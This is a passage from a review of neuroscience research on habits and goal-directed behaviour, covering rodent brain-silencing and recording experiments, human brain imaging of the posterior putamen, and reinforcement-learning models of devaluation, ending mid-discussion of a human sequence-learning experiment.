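*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports a chemogenetic experiment on the dorsolateral striatum (DLS). In chemogenetics, a virus makes neurons produce an artificial receptor, so that a drug can later quieten them. All the mice received the drug half an hour before each test, but only some had the receptor in the DLS. Overtrained mice switched from habitual to goal-directed responding when their DLS was silenced. Because the control mice received the same drug, its side effects can't explain the difference.

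Disabling the posterior DMS has the opposite effect. Yin, Ostlund and colleagues found that lesions there abolished sensitivity to devaluation and degradation, whether made before or after training. They also silenced the region temporarily with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The rats could still distinguish the two levers and the two rewards, but neither devaluation nor degradation affected how they pressed. A goal-directed rat therefore seems to have another process that keeps it pressing when the DMS stops working.

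The evidence that goal-directed knowledge survives beneath a habit is better than the evidence that a habit already exists beneath goal-directed control. Becoming sensitive to the value of food is good evidence of goal-directed control, but becoming insensitive to it is weak evidence of a habit. The muscimol rats' intact discrimination rules out the crudest kinds of confusion, but it doesn't show directly that a stimulus-response link was driving their lever pressing.

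Optogenetics can silence neurons for seconds at a time. A virus makes the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and a thin optical fibre delivers light to them. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used this method to inhibit infralimbic cortex in mice only at the moment of a press. Habitual mice became sensitive to a change in the relation between pressing and reward. The region therefore seems to influence individual presses as well as the animal's general state.

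*Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry* describes an experiment in which Smith and colleagues overtrained rats in a T-shaped maze until devaluing the reward no longer affected their route. When the researchers briefly silenced infralimbic cortex, the rats lost this habit and then developed a new one. When they silenced the same cortex again, the new habit disappeared and the original one returned. Infralimbic cortex therefore seems to favour the most recent habit, while older ones remain intact. If it simply switched habits on, the second silencing should have produced goal-directed behaviour.

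### Changing the room instead of the brain

A rat can also lose a habit without any interference with its brain. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments by Steinfeld and Bouton in which rats first learned to press a lever in one chamber, with too little training for a habit to form. The rats then had much more training in a second chamber. After the researchers devalued the food in both chambers, the rats pressed habitually in the second chamber but were goal-directed in the first. In another experiment, they were goal-directed in a third chamber, where they had never pressed the lever.

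This supports the conclusion from silencing, because the original learning had again survived, but it also suggests an objection to those experiments. If habits depend so heavily on context, and if switching off part of a rat's cortex makes it feel different from usual, then silencing may work partly by changing the context. The habit would then disappear even if the silenced region had no special role in habits. Giving every animal the same drug doesn't fully answer this objection, because the drug produces the neural change in only some of them.

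The objection can't explain the whole pattern, though. A general change of state should push behaviour in the same direction whichever region is silenced. Silencing the posterior DMS presumably also changes how a rat feels, yet it pushes behaviour towards insensitivity. The objection is stronger against the experiments on infralimbic cortex and the DLS taken alone. A good control would be to silence an unrelated region in overtrained animals and check that the habit persists.

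### Learning an action and performing it later

The lesion results suggest that prelimbic cortex and the posterior DMS are parts of one goal-directed system, but that the animal needs them at different times. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, silenced prelimbic cortex either throughout training or only at the test. Rats still took account of the food's value when the region was silenced only at the test, but those trained with it silenced were insensitive to that value, even though the region was working again by the test.

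Prelimbic cortex therefore helps a rat learn what an action leads to, but a trained rat can use that knowledge for goal-directed control without prelimbic cortex. The posterior DMS is necessary for both the learning and the later use.

The rats trained without prelimbic cortex still learned to press and kept pressing, so something other than knowledge of the outcome must have supported their behaviour from early on. Tran-Tu-Yen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of association compete from the beginning of training, rather than one replacing the other with practice.

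According to *Central Thalamic-Medial Prefrontal Control of Adaptive Responding in the Rat*, lesions of the mediodorsal thalamus, like prelimbic lesions, abolish the effect of devaluation only when made before the initial training. Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on communication between the thalamus and prelimbic cortex. In *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, rats with the connection between the two regions cut learned to press at a similar rate to controls, but devaluation had less effect on them (p = 0.026 for the difference).

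*Prefrontal Corticostriatal Disconnection Blocks the Acquisition of Goal-Directed Action* (Hart, Bradfield and Balleine, 2018) comes closest to showing that a circuit, and not just a collection of regions, supports goal-directed learning. It tested the connection from prelimbic cortex to the posterior DMS. Because prelimbic cortex in each hemisphere projects to the striatum on both sides, the experimenters destroyed prelimbic cortex on one side, destroyed the posterior DMS on one side, and cut the fibres that cross between the hemispheres.

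If the prelimbic and DMS lesions are both on the left, the right hemisphere still has an intact cortex connected to an intact striatum. If the prelimbic lesion is on the left and the DMS lesion is on the right, the remaining cortex is on the right and the remaining striatum is on the left, connected only by the crossing fibres. Cutting those fibres disconnects the two completely. Both groups of rats have lost the same amount of tissue and differ only in whether any connection remains.

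Only complete disconnection abolished goal-directed learning. Rats that kept either the same-side or the crossing connection learned normally. In another experiment, Hart and colleagues replaced part of the permanent damage with a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning, which they infused into the DMS during training. This also disrupted goal-directed learning, which shows that the disconnection matters during training.

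The basolateral amygdala, one of a group of nuclei deep in the brain that contribute to emotion and to learning about reward, is necessary for goal-directed control but does not work through prelimbic cortex. Coutureau, Marchand and Di Scala (2009), in *Goal-directed responding is sensitive to lesions to the prelimbic cortex*, found that lesions of either region impaired goal-directed responding, but disconnecting the two did not. This would make sense if the amygdala and prelimbic cortex each send necessary input to the DMS by separate routes.

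### More regions than the two-circuit scheme includes

Goal-directed control also depends on premotor cortex, an area better known for its role in movement. Gremel and Costa (2013), in *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, damaged it in mice. They reused the design of their other 2013 experiment, with each mouse on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. Six sham-lesioned mice pressed less for devalued food in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. Seven mice with premotor lesions did not press less in either. They pressed normally in training, so the lesion hadn't affected the movement itself.

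To check whether the lesion had made it hard for mice to remember which setting they were in, Gremel and Costa trained separate groups on one schedule each. After ratio training, sham-operated mice were again sensitive to devaluation and mice with lesions were not. After interval training, the lesion made no difference. These results agree with the first experiment, although the ratio group included only four mice with lesions.

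Sensitivity to the value of food involves more than one ability, since an animal can know that it doesn't want a food and apply this to one response but not to another. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, damaged part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. They tested whether rats adjusted to devaluation when an action earned the food and when a cue signaled it. The lesions disrupted the adjustment to the cue but not the adjustment of the action. The rats with prelimbic lesions in the 2003 experiment showed the opposite pattern: they visited the food tray less after devaluation but kept pressing.

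Infralimbic cortex doesn't always promote habits. In experiments reported in the University of Vermont dissertation *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, rats learned a response that was goal-directed in one context and habitual in another. Silencing infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit, the reverse of what Coutureau and Killcross found in overtrained rats.

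The two findings may be compatible. The rats in the dissertation had performed the same response both as a habit and as a goal-directed action, and the context signalled which mode applied. If infralimbic cortex helps to select the most recent or most relevant kind of control, silencing it could favour either mode, depending on what the animal had learned and where. This would also fit the maze experiment, in which silencing brought back an older habit. This explanation is a guess that no single one of these experiments tested, but it fits the three results better than calling infralimbic cortex the "habit region" does.

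### Two inputs to the DMS with opposite effects

The DMS is usually considered part of the goal-directed loop. Giovanniello, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit*, found that it also receives an input that promotes habits. They began with chronic stress, which makes people and animals rely more on habits. For 14 days, they exposed mice to two of six mild stressors a day, such as damp bedding, a tilted cage, white noise or brief restraint. Control mice received the same amount of handling. All the mice then learned to press a lever for food pellets.

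The mice trained for four days on a ratio schedule, which normally leaves them goal-directed. The 22 control mice pressed less for devalued pellets, but the 25 stressed mice did not. Across the two tests, stressed mice made a larger share of their presses for the devalued food than control mice did, by an estimated 5 to 24 percentage points. The stressed mice had learned to press at a normal rate and ate as much as the others, so a general loss of motivation or learning ability doesn't explain the difference.

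A contingency degradation test gave the same result. Each press still earned a pellet with a probability of 0.1, but free pellets now reduced ΔP to zero. The next day, control mice that had undergone degradation pressed less than control mice that had not, while degradation made no difference in stressed mice. The groups contained only seven or eight mice each, but the interaction was clear (p = 0.002).

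The researchers then studied two pathways that reach the DMS from neighbouring parts of the amygdala, the basolateral amygdala and the central amygdala. They used light to inhibit or stimulate one pathway for a few seconds each time the mouse earned a pellet. They did not manipulate either pathway during the devaluation test, so any effect had to come from what the mouse had learned. Comparison mice received the light but lacked the light-sensitive protein. The numbers of mice are in brackets.

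| Pathway to the DMS | Manipulation at each reward | Stress and training | Comparison mice | Manipulated mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Inhibited | No stress, 4 days, ratio | Goal-directed (10) | Habitual (11) |
| Basolateral amygdala | Stimulated | Stress, 4 days, interval | Habitual (9) | Goal-directed (10) |
| Central amygdala | Inhibited | No stress, long interval training | Habitual (11) | Goal-directed (11) |
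| Central amygdala | Inhibited | Stress, 4 days, interval | Habitual (7) | Goal-directed (9) |
| Central amygdala | Stimulated | No stress, ratio | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Central amygdala | Stimulated | Milder stress, 4 days, ratio | Goal-directed (10) | Habitual (12) |

The basolateral pathway is necessary for learning what an action leads to, and stimulating it restores that learning in stressed mice. The central pathway is necessary for habits to form, whether through long training or stress. Stimulating it didn't produce habits in unstressed mice, but did in mice that had been through a milder programme of one stressor a day, which was too weak to produce habits by itself. Activity in this pathway therefore contributes to habit formation but isn't sufficient without some other effect of stress.

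Giovanniello and colleagues repeated the two rescue experiments with chemogenetics, and both again restored sensitivity to devaluation in stressed mice. Inhibiting the central pathway should have left unstressed mice goal-directed, but the 13 mice in this group didn't press reliably less for devalued food (p = 0.46). Six unstressed mice with an activated basolateral pathway didn't either (p = 0.38). These groups are small, and the researchers report that behaviour in the activated mice was variable. Still, it looks as though changing either pathway in a healthy animal may disturb goal-directed learning a little.

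The basolateral result also conflicts with an earlier experiment, in which rodents still learned what their actions led to after researchers destroyed the neurons that project from the basolateral amygdala to the DMS. Giovanniello and colleagues suggest that permanent destruction gives the brain time to compensate, while a few seconds of inhibition doesn't. That is plausible, and their result agrees with older experiments in which disconnecting the amygdala from the DMS impaired goal-directed behaviour. But the same argument could apply to other lesion studies that found no effect, including some used to argue that a region isn't involved in a given mode.

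### Inflammation in the posterior DMS

Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, found that inflammation in the posterior DMS made behavior more goal-directed. If the region supports goal-directed control, impairing it should instead produce more habits. They injected it with lipopolysaccharide, a bacterial toxin that provokes inflammation, because people with compulsive disorders often have inflammation in the corresponding part of the brain. The injections did not significantly reduce the number of neurons, so this wasn't a lesion in the usual sense.

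The rats then pressed a single lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, in two sessions a day for eight days. When the researchers devalued the sucrose with lithium chloride, the 18 shams kept pressing, as expected after such training, but the 23 rats with inflammation pressed less. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.043), but in an experiment with other rats, devaluation also had a larger effect on rats with inflammation than on shams when the animals weren't very hungry. With ordinary hunger, the two groups did not differ.

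The inflamed rats were also more motivated. They kept pressing for longer in a test where each reward required five more presses than the last. Their motivation could explain why they performed better when they weren't very hungry. But it is a poor explanation for their lack of habits because, as Abiero and colleagues point out, greater motivation usually makes habits form faster.

Recordings from slices of the rats' brains showed that neurons in the inflamed region fired less readily. The researchers suspected that astrocytes, support cells that influence nearby neurons, were responsible. In other rats, they used chemogenetics to activate a signalling pathway in astrocytes of the posterior DMS. Neurons close to these cells fired more readily, although this result comes from only seven neurons in two animals. When the researchers activated the astrocytes before a devaluation test, rats that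 had learned normally stopped taking the food's value into account.

Killing the neurons in the posterior DMS makes rats insensitive to devaluation, and making the neurons more excitable can do the same, but making them less excitable can make rats unusually sensitive to it. No simple rule about the amount of activity in the DMS explains all three results. Abiero and colleagues favour the explanation that particular groups of neurons represent particular pairs of actions and outcomes, and that goal-directed choice requires the right group to be active while the others are quiet. A general increase in excitability could blur this pattern, and a general decrease might sharpen it. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

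The midbrain inflammation described above also prevented habits, but by cutting the dopamine supply to the DLS. Damage to the habit circuit and a disturbance in the goal-directed one can therefore produce the same behaviour, so the devaluation test alone can't show which has occurred.

### How far the map holds

The central result of the lesion experiments still holds after the later findings. Researchers can remove an animal's sensitivity to outcomes and leave it able to press a lever, and they can restore that sensitivity in an animal that had stopped showing it. They have done so with toxins, drugs and light, in rats and mice. These results would be hard to explain if the brain had only one means of controlling a lever press and damage merely improved or impaired it, because damage in some places reliably leads the animal to use knowledge it had not been using.

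The evidence is weaker for a map that assigns each region to one mode. The posterior DMS is necessary for goal-directed control, but it also receives the central amygdala input that mice need to form habits. Prelimbic cortex is necessary during goal-directed learning but not afterward. Infralimbic cortex can support either mode, depending on the animal's history. The label that fits each region depends on which connection researchers interfered with and when.

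Habit and goal-directed control may therefore map better onto connections than onto regions. The disconnection experiments and the work on the amygdala already divide the brain by connection, and two pathways can have opposite effects even where they end in the same patch of striatum. This still supports separate contributions to habit and goal-directed control, but the two systems are better described as overlapping sets of pathways through shared tissue than as adjacent regions.

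## Recordings and brain imaging during learning

To learn what a region does in an intact brain, researchers record from neurons or scan the brain during learning. Lesions show only what an animal can no longer do without the region. Researchers usually expect involvement to shift from the DMS to the DLS as a habit forms, an idea that Giannone and colleagues list among the main ones in the field. If activity follows control, it should fall in the DMS and rise in the DLS, but few recordings have found both changes.

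### The posterior putamen in people

Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons.

In the 2009 overtraining experiment, people pressed keys for snacks in a scanner on one day or on three. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty compared the brain's response to a picture that started a block of pressing with its response to a picture that started a rest (*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*). In the three-day group, the difference between the two responses in the right posterior putamen, the rough human counterpart of the DLS, grew from the first two sessions to the last two, and also grew within each day.

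A scan contains so many voxels that some will appear to change by chance, so researchers have to correct for the number they search. Tricomi and colleagues corrected only for the voxels in the putamen, which they had chosen in advance because of the rodent work, and the rise was then significant (p = 0.036). They found no significant difference in the putamen when they compared the three-day and one-day groups directly. The main evidence is therefore a change within people who were also becoming more practised and more familiar with the pictures.

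Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex built up as people waited for the next reward, and this buildup did not clearly change over the three days. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* describes other imaging work that links goal-directed choice to this area and to the anterior caudate. In that work, ventromedial prefrontal activity depends on the value of the outcome, and caudate activity depends on how closely action and outcome are connected. Tricomi and colleagues concluded that the two circuits run at the same time and compete, with the DLS gradually gaining influence. On that view, a habit can form without the brain's representation of the goal weakening.

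Most attempts to reproduce the behavioural effect have failed, which weakens the rise in putamen activity as evidence about habits. The rise also isn't specific to habits. *A chronometric relationship between circuits underlying learning and error monitoring* reports that putamen activity increased as people learned a task, after wrong responses as well as correct ones.

The putamen also responds to changes in value. In *Motivational control of habits*, a preregistered study, 41 people learned which symbols went with which currencies, and one currency then became worthless. The putamen's response to that currency's symbol fell, which shouldn't happen in a region that only links stimuli to responses. But the symbol had also stopped prompting people to press for that currency, so the drop may only reflect their weaker tendency to respond.

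### Predicting who will ignore a devalued reward

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) asked whether brain activity during training predicts how people behave after devaluation. Their 199 participants swiped left or right on a trackball to collect gold and silver coins. After 20 short blocks, the researchers announced that the piggy bank for one type of coin was full. Participants then chose coins from a display, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't clearly prefer the type that still counted. In the final test, both cues appeared for 90 seconds with the coins hidden, and participants could swipe either way.

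Someone who swiped only for the valued coin scored 1, and someone who divided their swipes equally scored 0.5. Scores clustered around these two values. The researchers classified people who scored at least 0.648 as goal-directed and the rest as habitual. They derived this cutoff from the first 108 participants.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict which of the two groups each person belonged to from patterns of brain activity during training, after removing differences related to how fast people swiped. They repeatedly trained it on three quarters of the first 108 people and tested it on the rest. The classifier succeeded only with activity from part of the left posterior putamen, where its accuracy was 62.7%. That is about 68 of the 108 people, compared with 55 if it had labeled everyone goal-directed.

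The researchers next tested the classifier, without retraining it, on 36 healthy people whose data they had set aside and on 55 psychiatric patients with various diagnoses. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen habitual person as more habitual than a randomly chosen goal-directed one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

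| Cohort | People | Goal-directed | Habitual | AUC | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, healthy | 108 | 55 | 53 | 0.656 | Not tested |
| Held out, healthy | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0.666 | 0.044 |
| Held out, patients | 55 | 26 | 29 | 0.739 | 0.001 |

The first AUC is not an independent test, because the researchers chose the voxels using the same people. The other two are stronger evidence, since an accidental pattern in the first group would be unlikely to predict behaviour in two new ones. The prediction is still modest. In the healthy held-out group, the classifier would rank a habitual and a goal-directed person in the wrong order about one time in three. Johri and colleagues call the accuracy too low for practical use and do not claim that the putamen causes the difference.

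It is also uncertain whether the people the researchers called habitual had formed habits. Training lasted only 12 to 20 minutes and used a ratio schedule, which tends to keep rats goal-directed. A person who forgot which swipe earned which coin would also divide their swipes equally. People who could report these pairings afterwards were more likely to be goal-directed (p = 0.003), while knowing which swipe went with which cue made no detectable difference. The classifier still performed above chance (AUC = 0.629) after the researchers removed a range of task-related, psychological and demographic differences. Activity in the posterior putamen therefore seems to predict who will fail to adjust, but the cause could be either weak knowledge of outcomes or strong habits.

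The classifier found no reliable difference in the anterior caudate or prefrontal cortex, although the lesion map suggests there should be one there too. This result is weak evidence that those regions are uninvolved. Johri and colleagues point out that the method works only if the relevant patterns are similar across people, and that prefrontal regions may matter mainly after devaluation, when the two modes favour different actions.

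### Slower switching after long practice

Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, scanned people both during training and after devaluation. Over three days, participants learned which of two aliens to feed with each of four cookies, and had to respond within 600 milliseconds. Two cookies appeared much more often than the others. A correct choice earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the other choice earned a coin worth 5. The researchers then made gold or diamonds worthless, so people did better by switching to the alien that gave the coin.

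As in Luque's experiments, the measure of habit was how much switching slowed people down, and switching slowed them more for the cookies they had practised most. With this measure, researchers can study a habit that interferes with a goal-directed choice without preventing it.

In the 28 people analysed, the well-practised cookies produced more activity in sensory and motor areas of cortex during training. Michiels and colleagues found no difference in the striatum when they searched the whole brain, but when they searched only the striatum, they found more activity in the posterior putamen on both sides. The less practised cookies produced more activity in the posterior caudate and parts of prefrontal cortex, roughly as the lesion map would predict.

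Activity in the left posterior putamen during training correlated with how much switching later slowed people down (r = 0.48, p = 0.01), but the researchers tested more than 25 regions, and no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If 25 tests were independent, the probability of at least one reaching p = 0.01 by chance would be about 22%. The correlation also fell to 0.32 (p = 0.1) when the researchers used raw response times without subtracting each person's speed in training.

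The researchers found no extra striatal activity while people switched away from well-practised responses, even when they restricted the search. They suggest that long practice may move control out of the striatum and into direct connections within cortex. That would differ from the shift between the DMS and the DLS, and it is hard to reconcile with experiments in which silencing the DLS removes a habit in overtrained rodents. The study had only 28 people and few switching trials, so a small effect in the putamen could easily have gone undetected.

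The three human studies agree on the posterior putamen, though Tricomi and colleagues found effects on the right, Johri and colleagues on the left, and Michiels and colleagues on both sides. Each study focused its analysis on regions already implicated by earlier work. This is a reasonable way to test a specific prediction, but it makes the agreement less convincing than if three unrestricted searches had found the same region.

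### Neurons in the DMS and DLS

In rodents, researchers can implant fine electrodes and record the firing of individual neurons. In *Coding Dynamics of the Striatal Networks During Learning*, Villet, Reynaud-Bouret and colleagues (2024) did this in seven rats learning to alternate between the left and right arms of a T-shaped maze. They recorded 293 neurons in the DMS of four rats and 357 in the DLS of the other three, from the first day until the rats made almost no mistakes.

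The proportion of neurons that responded to events in the maze gives some support for a handover. In the last of four learning stages, it fell in the DMS (p = 0.03) and tended to rise in the DLS (p = 0.07). The researchers then tried to predict from neural activity which of 12 possible paths the rat was taking. Predictions based on firing rates alone were no better than chance. Predictions that also used how each neuron's firing influenced the others were better than chance, and they improved with training in both regions. These predictions were more accurate for the DMS overall, even though fewer of its neurons responded to maze events by the end.

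Villet and colleagues conclude that both regions support performance at every stage, which counts against a gradual shift of control from one to the other. An earlier study also found that this task requires both regions from the beginning. But the rats never took a devaluation test, so it is unknown whether their accurate running was habitual. The data for the two regions also came from different animals, so they can't show how the regions interact.

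Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, recorded both regions in the same rats and tested for habits. Their procedure, in which a lever repeatedly appears, quickly makes rats insensitive to devaluation. Each time the lever appeared, the rat had to press it five times for a reward. Nine rats had electrodes from the start of training, and another eight received them after more than eight weeks.

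Early in training, most responsive DLS neurons fired more during the presses, while most responsive DMS neurons fired less. In the rats with long training, the average activity of the two regions no longer differed significantly. The lesion map would instead suggest that their activity diverges as the DLS takes over. The DMS also remained engaged, since the firing of many neurons in both regions still varied with how the rat performed on each trial.

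Devaluation did not significantly reduce pressing in either group (p = 0.06 after early training and p = 0.09 after long training). With so few rats, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence of habit. But if both groups were habitual, Vandaele and colleagues found two quite different patterns of striatal activity accompanying habitual pressing.

### Imaging the whole striatum in rodents

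Imaging can compare all parts of the striatum in the same animal. Bergmann, Lichtman and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to instrumental learning in the mouse*, scanned ten mice over several days as they learned to lick for water after one odour and not after another. From the first ten scanning blocks to the last ten, the DMS response to correct licks changed little, from 0.50% to 0.63% (p = 0.19). The DLS response rose from 0.55% to 0.94%, but the increase was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.017, threshold 0.0167). The clearest increase was in the ventral striatum (p = 0.009), which the simple two-region account leaves out.

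The DLS responded to correct licks, more strongly when they were fast, but not to licks after the wrong odour, so its activity did not reflect licking alone. It may have reflected the learned link between odour and lick, or the water, which the mouse received only after a correct lick. Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't fully separate reward from movement and smell. They did not test devaluation, so they can link increased DLS activity only to better performance.

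The closest thing to a handover appears in *Acquisition of auditory discrimination mediated by different processes through two distinct circuits*, which used a radioactive form of glucose to measure activity while rats learned to tell sounds apart. Compared with day 2, activity was higher in the front part of the DLS on day 6 and lower in the DMS on day 24. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they only partly support a handover because they came 18 days apart and the brain-wide analysis did not correct for the number of voxels.

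### When active regions are not in control

Lesion and recording results can differ without either being wrong, because a region may carry information that the current behaviour doesn't depend on. Striatal neurons receive signals about position, movement and reward from many parts of cortex. If researchers can predict a rat's path from activity in the dorsomedial striatum (DMS), the DMS may be selecting the path, or it may be receiving a copy of a choice made elsewhere. Silencing the region would distinguish between these possibilities, but predicting the path more accurately would not. Researchers face the same problem when they decode information from artificial networks.

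Two regions may also work in parallel while only one controls the response. A rat that still wants sucrose will press the lever whether it acts out of habit or to get the sucrose. Activity in both circuits could therefore predict every press, even if the habit circuit alone controlled it. If an experimenter silenced the habit circuit, the goal-directed circuit could take over. This seems to happen in overtrained mice, which become goal-directed when the DLS is silenced.

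Control could therefore pass from the DMS to the DLS without any decline in DMS activity, so Villet and Vandaele's evidence against a handover of activity doesn't rule out a handover of control. Lesion and silencing experiments are better evidence about control, though their results don't imply that the change is gradual or complete.

A fall in activity can also be misleading. *Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling* describes studies in which firing and brief dopamine release in the DLS fell during long training, although lesions show that habits depend on the region. One explanation is that practice weakens irrelevant inputs and leaves a smaller group of neurons that respond more strongly. *Refinement of efficient encodings of movement in the dorsolateral striatum throughout learning* also reports that DLS activity during locomotion fell with learning.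 A region may therefore become less active because it has become more efficient, and greater activity does not necessarily mean that it has gained control.

Few studies have tested whether the brain regions that are active during habitual responses in people are necessary for them. *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes* notes that well-practised responses engage the posterior putamen in healthy people, but nobody had shown that the gradual failure of the putamen in Parkinson's disease disrupts these responses. Michiels and colleagues used magnetic stimulation intended to inhibit the left premotor cortex, which is connected to the putamen. People became more accurate with both well-practised and less practised cookies, before and after devaluation, so the effect was not specific to habits.

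Correlations can still test claims about activity itself, such as the claim that the DMS becomes inactive once a habit has formed. They are more informative about control when the task separates habitual from goal-directed behavior. Johri and colleagues cite rodent experiments in which DLS neurons were less engaged during goal-directed actions, and DLS activity at the start of a sequence was related to how much the animal later pursued a devalued reward. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* reports that waves of dopamine release began in the DMS when reward depended on what the animal did, and in the DLS when it did not.

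Most of the evidence about learning comes from training, when habit and goal-directed control usually lead to the same response. A single devaluation test gives too little data for most brain scans, and Tricomi and colleagues had to exclude their three-minute test from the imaging analysis. Johri and colleagues suggest repeatedly devaluing a reward and restoring its value, which would let researchers scan many moments when the two modes lead to different actions.

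## Formal models: how many controllers the behaviour requires

Researchers can write habit and goal-directed control as algorithms and calculate exactly where their behaviour should differ. The results complicate the usual two-controller account, because quite different algorithms can pass or fail the same behavioural test, and some of them need only one controller.

### Four algorithms and one lever

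Suppose a rat can press a lever or leave it alone. A press makes the feeder click with probability 0.8, and sucrose always follows a click. Not pressing leads to nothing. Sucrose is worth 1 to the rat, and everything else is worth 0. After long training, the experimenter takes the lever away and makes the rat averse to sucrose, which lowers the value of sucrose to 0. The calculations below give the value of pressing when the lever returns, before the rat has pressed it again.

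In the equations, s is the rat's current state (its situation), a is an action, and s′ is the state that follows. R(s′) is the reward in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. It is 1 in this example because each trial ends after two steps. An arrow means the expression on the right replaces the quantity on the left. The first three algorithms follow *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), with slightly simpler notation.

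A model-free learner stores one value, Q(s, a), for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ

δ = R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of each adjustment. The prediction error δ is the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in the next state, so the value of a press depends partly on the value already stored for the click. In the example, the value after a click climbs to 1, and the value of pressing settles at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Devaluing the sucrose leaves this value at 0.8, because the rat hasn't pressed since. If η is 0.1 and the first press of the test produces nothing, the value falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72, just as it would in a rat that still likes sucrose.

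A model-based learner stores the probability of each transition, T(s′ | s, a), and the reward in each state. It works out the value of an action when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Σ means the sum over all possible next states. Before devaluation, a click is worth 1 and a press is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. After devaluation, R(sucrose) is 0, so the click and the press are both worth 0.

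The successor representation lies between these two. For each action, the learner stores M(s, a, x), the number of times it expects to visit each future state x, with later visits discounted:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R(x)

M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + η[1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x)]

Here Σ sums over all future states x, and 1(s′ = x) is 1 if the next state is x and 0 otherwise. In this update, a′ is the action the learner takes next. The rule has the same form as the model-free one, but it counts visits instead of rewards. After training, a press predicts 0.8 visits to the click and 0.8 to sucrose. Multiplying the visits to sucrose by its value gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 before devaluation and 0.8 × 0 = 0 afterwards. The learner adjusts immediately, without working through the steps between the lever and the sucrose.

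The last algorithm contains no rewards at all. In the account of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, a habit grows stronger simply because the animal repeats an action. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, use a rule of this kind:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[c(a) − H(s, a)]

H is the habit strength, α is its learning rate, and c(a) is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others. If α is 0.1 and H starts at 0, 20 presses in a row raise H to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Making the sucrose worthless does not change H. Another press raises H to about 0.89 even if that press earns nothing, so a rat governed only by habit strength would never stop. The account therefore needs a second controller that can start and stop the pressing.

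The table includes one further change, in which sucrose keeps its value but no longer follows the click.

| Algorithm | After training | Sucrose loses its value | Sucrose no longer follows the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model-based value | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Successor representation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Habit strength | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Devaluation can't distinguish a model-free value from a habit strength, though they are very different things to learn. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning is a poor model of habit because reward drives it entirely, while habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. The value-free rule avoids this objection. Mouse researchers use the same equation, which they call a "choice kernel", to model an animal's tendency to repeat its choices (*Hidden state inference requires abstract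 contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*).

But repetition alone doesn't explain why the spacing of practice mattered in Adams's experiments. If habit strength depended only on the number of presses, rats would form a strong habit whether they practised over two days or ten. Something else would have to determine when the habit takes over.

Contingency degradation separates the algorithms differently. If the experimenter also delivers sucrose with probability 0.8 when the rat doesn't press, a model-free learner with enough experience will store a value of 0.8 for not pressing, and pressing will lose its advantage. Pressing also loses its advantage under model-based evaluation and the successor representation. Only habit strength is unaffected by the free sucrose. A model-free rat could therefore pass a long enough degradation test, which is another reason not to treat "model-free"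 and "habitual" as synonyms.

### Changing the route to the reward

In the last column of the table, the experimenter has removed the lever, and the rat has learned that a click now leads to an empty cup. The rat still likes sucrose. A model-based learner updates the transition from click to sucrose, and its next calculation gives pressing a value of 0. A learner that uses the successor representation corrects its predictions for the click, but its stored prediction for the lever still includes 0.8 visits to sucrose and can't change until it presses again.

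Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment that used this difference to test people. Participants learned two sequences of three states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, where the experimenters had swapped either the rewards at the end or the transitions that led to them. In both conditions, the starting state that used to lead to $1 now led to $10, but participants had not seen the starting states since the change.

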